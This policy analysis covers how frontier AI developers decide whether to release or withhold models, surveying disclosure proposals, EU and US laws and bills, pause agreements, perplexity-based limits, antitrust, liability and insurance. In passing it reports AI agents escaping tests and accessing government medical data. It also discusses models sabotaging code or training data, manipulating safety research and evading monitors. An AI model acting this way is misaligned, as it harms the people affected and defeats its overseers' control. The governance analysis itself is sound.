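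The Act's introductory text also suggests that a general-purpose model falls outside the rules if a company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. Building the next commercial model seems fairly essential to providing a product, but regulators and courts could see it differently. Until they decide, developers can't be sure of their duties, and this uncertainty will matter most for models that are never released.

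AI Futures Notes warns that laws of this kind may make the problem worse. Extra tests and reports before release make public deployment slower and more expensive, while internal use continues. Legal liability could have the same effect, because customers and bystanders can sue over direct harm, and internal use may cause none until much later. The objection isn't decisive, since a law can put equal duties on internal use, but it is a reason to check how any new rule would affect both release and internal use.

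### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information about internally deployed models:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model is related to public ones; its scores on tests of AI research and programming; the share of internal computing it uses |
| Usage | Its tasks; whether it works unsupervised for minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
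| Safety measures | How the company monitors it; whether testers have tried to make it fool the monitors; its results on tests of misbehaviour |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; roughly how many employees have access; what the company does after worrying behaviour |

Usage figures may be the most informative. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its training process in a month, an unreleased model writes 8,000 of them, and human experts review half of those, so 4,000 enter the process without expert review. Readers could judge the danger much better from that figure than from a statement that the company keeps people "in the loop". If the figure rose to 7,000 the next quarter, they would also know that human control was weakening.

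Disclosure has drawbacks. A report that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. Details of the monitoring could help a thief, or the model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. They also propose that developers report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that these measures can't remove the embarrassment of revealing a risky practice. That embarrassment is presumably also why a company might leave the practice out of its reports.

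Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report would argue that this use is safe. They offer a single format that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules. Developers would give most information about insider threats (employees who might misuse or steal a model) to regulators in confidence.

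Amodei's proposals go further, because they would let the government act on the reports. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and regulators could block internal use as well as commercial release. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over it because the science of risk assessment is immature.

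thezvi doubts that reports alone will change much, since a company that wants to satisfy the letter of the law can write one document for the regulator and run its business by another. He notes that Anthropic already has a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents isn't evidence of bad faith, because a law and a company policy may cover different things. But it does mean that someone has to compare the reports with what staff actually do.

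### Which risks withholding changes

Withholding a model helps mainly by reducing misuse by outsiders, at least while they have no adequate substitute. It also protects customers from the model's mistakes and denies competitors its outputs. AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces the danger of catastrophic misuse in the short term. It says the effect over the next one to five years is uncertain, because early release could also help people understand the risks and prepare for them.

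Other risks remain. Thieves can steal a model that has no customers, and may want it more if they can't buy anything similar. Employees can misuse it. It can break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did, or damage the company's own systems. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Anthropic has been working on some of these dangers. Mathur reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. That work is necessary whether or not Anthropic releases the models.

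Keeping a model inside the company also makes some dangers harder to notice. Suppose a model commits a certain kind of sabotage once in a million tasks. If customers gave it ten million tasks a day, it would commit about ten acts of sabotage daily, spread over many organisations that could compare their experiences. If the company's own staff gave it 50,000 tasks a day, it would commit about one every 20 days. That is far less sabotage, but each case could end up in the code or training data of the next model, and the only people able to find it would be colleagues of the people who rely on the model.

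Outsiders would also find it harder to judge how capable the best models are, how quickly they are improving and how much power their owner is gaining. A government that knows only the public models may prepare for the wrong level of ability. Regular reports and independent evaluations can provide some of what the public would have learned from using the model. But they need to begin when the company starts to rely on the model, which may be months before it decides whether to release it.

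## What would change the default

Developers usually release their models because critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, delay costs money, and when one developer waits, a rival's best option is often to launch. A reform that changes none of these conditions will mostly add paperwork. By December 2026, governments, developers and their critics had proposed several reforms that might do more.

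### Law

Law can shift the burden of proof by making a developer wait for approval. It can also make delay cheaper, because developers don't fall behind their rivals when a rule holds them all up. In the earlier example, a seven-week delay cost $1.6 billion if the rival launched on time, but about $80 million if the rival was equally late.

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

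These powers mostly apply after release. Developers must have outside experts test their most capable models and must monitor them once they are on sale, but they don't need the Commission's permission to launch. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays on the market until the Commission acts.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety, and others asked more than 30 companies about their training data. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents,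 but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

Limited staff and access could weaken these powers. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. In May, European regulators could examine the strongest models only if developers volunteered access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that after four or five meetings, Anthropic had still not agreed to let them examine Mythos. The Commission is now building secure facilities to test models itself. A developer could also launch everywhere except Europe, which would protect Europeans from some risks but not from an attacker abroad.

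California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as transparency legislation. Such laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. They don't give the state a general power to refuse a release, although a damaging report could embarrass the developer or help someone sue it later.

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering going further by requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new medicines. The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It lets developers choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners,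 and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. PPC Land called the order a "full circle" back to the Biden policy that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier, although Biden's order had imposed requirements.

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". But the government would have the burden of proof. If tests put the chance of a catastrophe between 1% and 10%, the Secretary would probably struggle to show that the risk was imminent.

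The June draft behind that bill would also make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer with a permissive plan could pass.

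The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, comes closest to changing the default. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before launching. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the developer could launch anyway if the government missed the deadline.

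| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | In force since August | Yes, but mostly by restricting or recalling a model after launch |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Passed; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | No general power; they require disclosure |
| US order of 2 June | In force | No, the review is voluntary |
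| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, if the government finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, if the NSA finishes its review in time |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Yes, if the developer refuses to take part in federal testing |

(The last bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the steep daily fines it would impose.)

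If a model can be released once its review deadline passes, whether it gets reviewed depends heavily on the agency's staffing. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and a review takes one team 45 days. One team could finish about eight of the 20 reviews, and the other 12 models would go on sale unreviewed. Three teams could handle all 20. But the NSA bill also covers substantial modifications, and if each developer submitted one new or modified model a month, the agency would need eight teams. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made the same criticism of an earlier plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, which had a deadline and gave the agency no power to block a release.

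None of these bills had become law by December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A weak federal law could also replace stronger state ones. The FRONTIER Act would bring state frontier-safety laws under federal control, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In November one of its original sponsors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only the less stringent state laws.

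### Agreement among developers

An agreement to delay release works by changing a developer's best response to its rivals. A developer loses little by waiting if it is confident they will wait too, so the agreement has to create that confidence.

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. Developers would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wants developers to slow down, not stop, and argues that the extra time would be much more useful now than in 2023. Models then couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people significantly, so studying them would have revealed little about today's dangers.

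Anthropic committed to only one of these steps, the evaluators. That commitment helps with the other steps, because a promise to slow down is worth more if outsiders can check it, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic or anyone else to withhold a model.

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It has more signatories but less force. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, so a signatory can't sue another for launching too early. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as relying on self-regulation within a four-layer system of oversight. No Chinese developer of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, signed it.

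### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its log-perplexity, a tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% once and 25% the next time. With natural logarithms, the two values are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

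OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times reports the scores below. The last column converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation | 37% |
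| about 0.91 | GPT-4 and reliable step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| below 0.80 | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics | over 45% |
| about 0.76 | Models regularly solving long-standing mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | A range ahead, where monitoring may start to work less well | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki has not named a first limit. Suppose developers chose 0.72, and agreed to cross it only after outside evaluators had planted sabotage in a developer's systems and the developer's monitors had caught 95% of it. A developer at 0.73 whose monitors caught 80% would have to wait, even if nobody had shown that its next model was dangerous. The developer would have the burden of proof for training a model but not for releasing it, so release could remain the default for every model above 0.72.

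The measure has serious weaknesses. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what developers add afterwards, such as reasoning at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

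Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 800, but the first divides it into 1,000 tokens and the second into 800. The first model's average score per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but developers would still need a test text that none of them had trained on.

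Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That makes a limit hard to choose, because the next dangerous ability could appear at 0.74 or at 0.66.

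Others were more positive. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz thinks the measure would be useful even if people could only compare models from the same developer. He notes that Anthropic prefers tests of particular abilities but has not named a concrete alternative. OpenAI also put itself at a disadvantage by publishing the figures, since competitors now know more about its progress, and this makes the proposal more credible than a general call for caution.

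### Verification and competition law

Developers can easily tell whether a rival has broken a promise not to release a model, because a public release is visible to everyone. It is much harder to check a promise not to train a model or use it internally. Embedded evaluators could measure a model's perplexity on a hidden text and inspect records of computing use, but they would need to see all of a company's computing, including what it rents from others. An agreement must also specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges, as Anthropic has acknowledged.

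An agreement that is clear enough to work may be illegal in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and that courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint promise to delay products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Even a court willing to hear a safety justification might reject it, because the Supreme Court rejected one in 1978, when engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

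Felstead compares versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses after its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk, but also little reason to trust that the others will wait. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. This would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A plaintiff would need evidence of the same commitments, notices and penalties that would make a pause reliable.

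Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already filed a proposed class action claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Public support for an essay seems much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract, but a long case with a threat of triple damages could discourage the companies even if they expected to win.

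Competition lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have emphasised joint safety protocols and presented slower releases only as a consequence. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes both.

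Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department's antitrust chief offered to meet developers with specific concerns. The agencies' 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks is a possible model, but it covers technical warnings, not release dates. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring all developers to stop at a stated threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The agreement would then mainly help work out what the law should require.

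### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer count losses that would otherwise fall on other people. In the earlier threshold example, a developer that bore a tenth of the loss would release at any risk below 33%, compared with 4.8% if it bore the whole loss. If the law made it liable for the whole loss, but victims could prove that its model caused the harm only half the time, its threshold would be about 9%. Liability also changes a rival's best reply, because launching alone is less attractive to a company that may have to pay for the damage.

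Mark Zuckerberg has argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, since consumers won't buy a dangerous product. This is fairly convincing when the harm falls on the customer, as when an agent deletes its owner's files, but not when it falls on someone else, such as a hospital attacked with somebody else's model.

Existing law covers some of these cases. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Trahan, would make it easier to sue over hacking by AI agents. Neither bill had passed by December, and a victim would still have to trace the attack to a particular model, which is hard if the attacker ran open weights on a private server.

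Insurance could make developers pay now for the risk of a later lawsuit. Suppose a developer wants cover for a $10 billion claim, and the insurer thinks there is a 2% chance of such a claim if the developer releases now and a 0.5% chance if it first spends seven weeks on repairs. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, the policy would cost $200 million now or $50 million after the repairs. The $150 million saving would justify the delay if rivals were also late and the delay cost $80 million, but not if the delay cost $1.6 billion.

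Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate such probabilities, and Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one. US nuclear law offers a partial solution. Reactor operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. A similar fund would give each AI developer a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But the law caps the nuclear industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers might bear the rest of a very large loss.

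Liability can also push developers towards internal use, where harm is harder to trace.

### Income without general release

If a developer can earn money from a model without releasing it generally, it loses less revenue by delaying general release. It can sell access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, sell a restricted version of the model, or sell the model's results.

Selected partners are unlikely to replace the public as the main customers for a general-purpose model, and some of those that most need its help, such as water companies and hospitals, couldn't pay much. Governments could pay for them, perhaps by buying a year of security checks for public hospitals from a developer that withholds its model. The developer could also borrow more easily against a guaranteed contract than against uncertain future subscriptions.

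If partners pay a high price because their competitors can't have the model, the developer has a reason to keep withholding it after the danger has passed. Exclusive access may also break antitrust law. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing could violate the Sherman Act, since members share information and get a model that others can't buy. A public buyer could reduce both problems by requiring the developer to admit any organisation that meets published security standards, and by ending the payments once the agreed repairs are complete.

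### Who should decide

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold the model but shouldn't have been the one to decide. Companies gain from having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the decision. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, developers that are behind have a strong incentive to ignore safety concerns. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned much trust, since it has repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

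ARI similarly argues that Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview was voluntary, and that little in current rules would make the next developer do the same. A company's own framework may not be enough either. ARI cites an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk but released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought this rating required.

In his June essay Amodei proposed a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A public agency or licensed private organisations would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if those risks were unacceptable.

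An outside judge would have the same unclear test results as the developer, but wouldn't lose sales by waiting. The default would change most if the law also made the developer prove its case for release.

A government with this power could delay a company it dislikes, or approve a model in return for favours. It may also want the model for itself. The order the Trump administration considered in May might have combined clearance before release with limits on companies' efforts to block government use of their models. Amodei would therefore restrict the power to the four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would help, because a judge could check whether a refusal really concerned one of those risks.

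Delay is another worry. New medicines typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, which Amodei blames partly on regulators' pessimistic assumptions. The NSA bill avoids this with its 60-day limit, but it lets models be released before the agency has finished reviewing them. A better rule might allow only a hosted version if the review runs past the limit. Customers would get the model, and the developer could still withdraw it if the review ended badly.

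Some worry about capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* raises this concern about Amodei, who has a financial stake in how AI is regulated. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes. Exempting small companies would reduce their costs, but a small developer can also publish dangerous open weights. It would be safer to base the exemption on a model's abilities than on its maker's revenue.

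Developers could capture private evaluators more directly if they choose and pay them, since an evaluator that refuses too many models may lose its customers. The government could reduce this risk by assigning evaluators and collecting the fees itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the NSA bill, thinks private testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government service might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

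### What would strengthen the case for release

Some changes would favour release. For example, safeguards that hold up under outside testing would be a good reason to release a hosted model. A convincing test would give skilled attackers plenty of time, full knowledge of the filters and a reward for getting past them. If they tried for three months to get help with a specified kind of attack and failed, the developer would have evidence that a criminal would fail too. The developer would have to repeat the test after major updates, and the result wouldn't justify publishing the weights.

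Release would also become easier to defend once a rival's model or an open-weight model matched the withheld one. The comparison should cover the ability that worried the developer, with each model under the safeguards that real users would face. A match in hacking would not justify releasing a model whose skill in biology was still unmatched.

The strongest evidence for release would be proof that withholding a model mainly harms defenders. Suppose a developer refuses 900 hospitals access to its model, and 90 of them are later attacked through flaws the model can find in a routine scan. If investigators discover that the attackers used a comparable open-weight model in 80 of those cases, withholding didn't stop those attackers and may have deprived the hospitals of a defence. This count would leave out attacks that withholding prevented, so the investigators would also need to find out what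 attackers without a substitute tried and failed to do.
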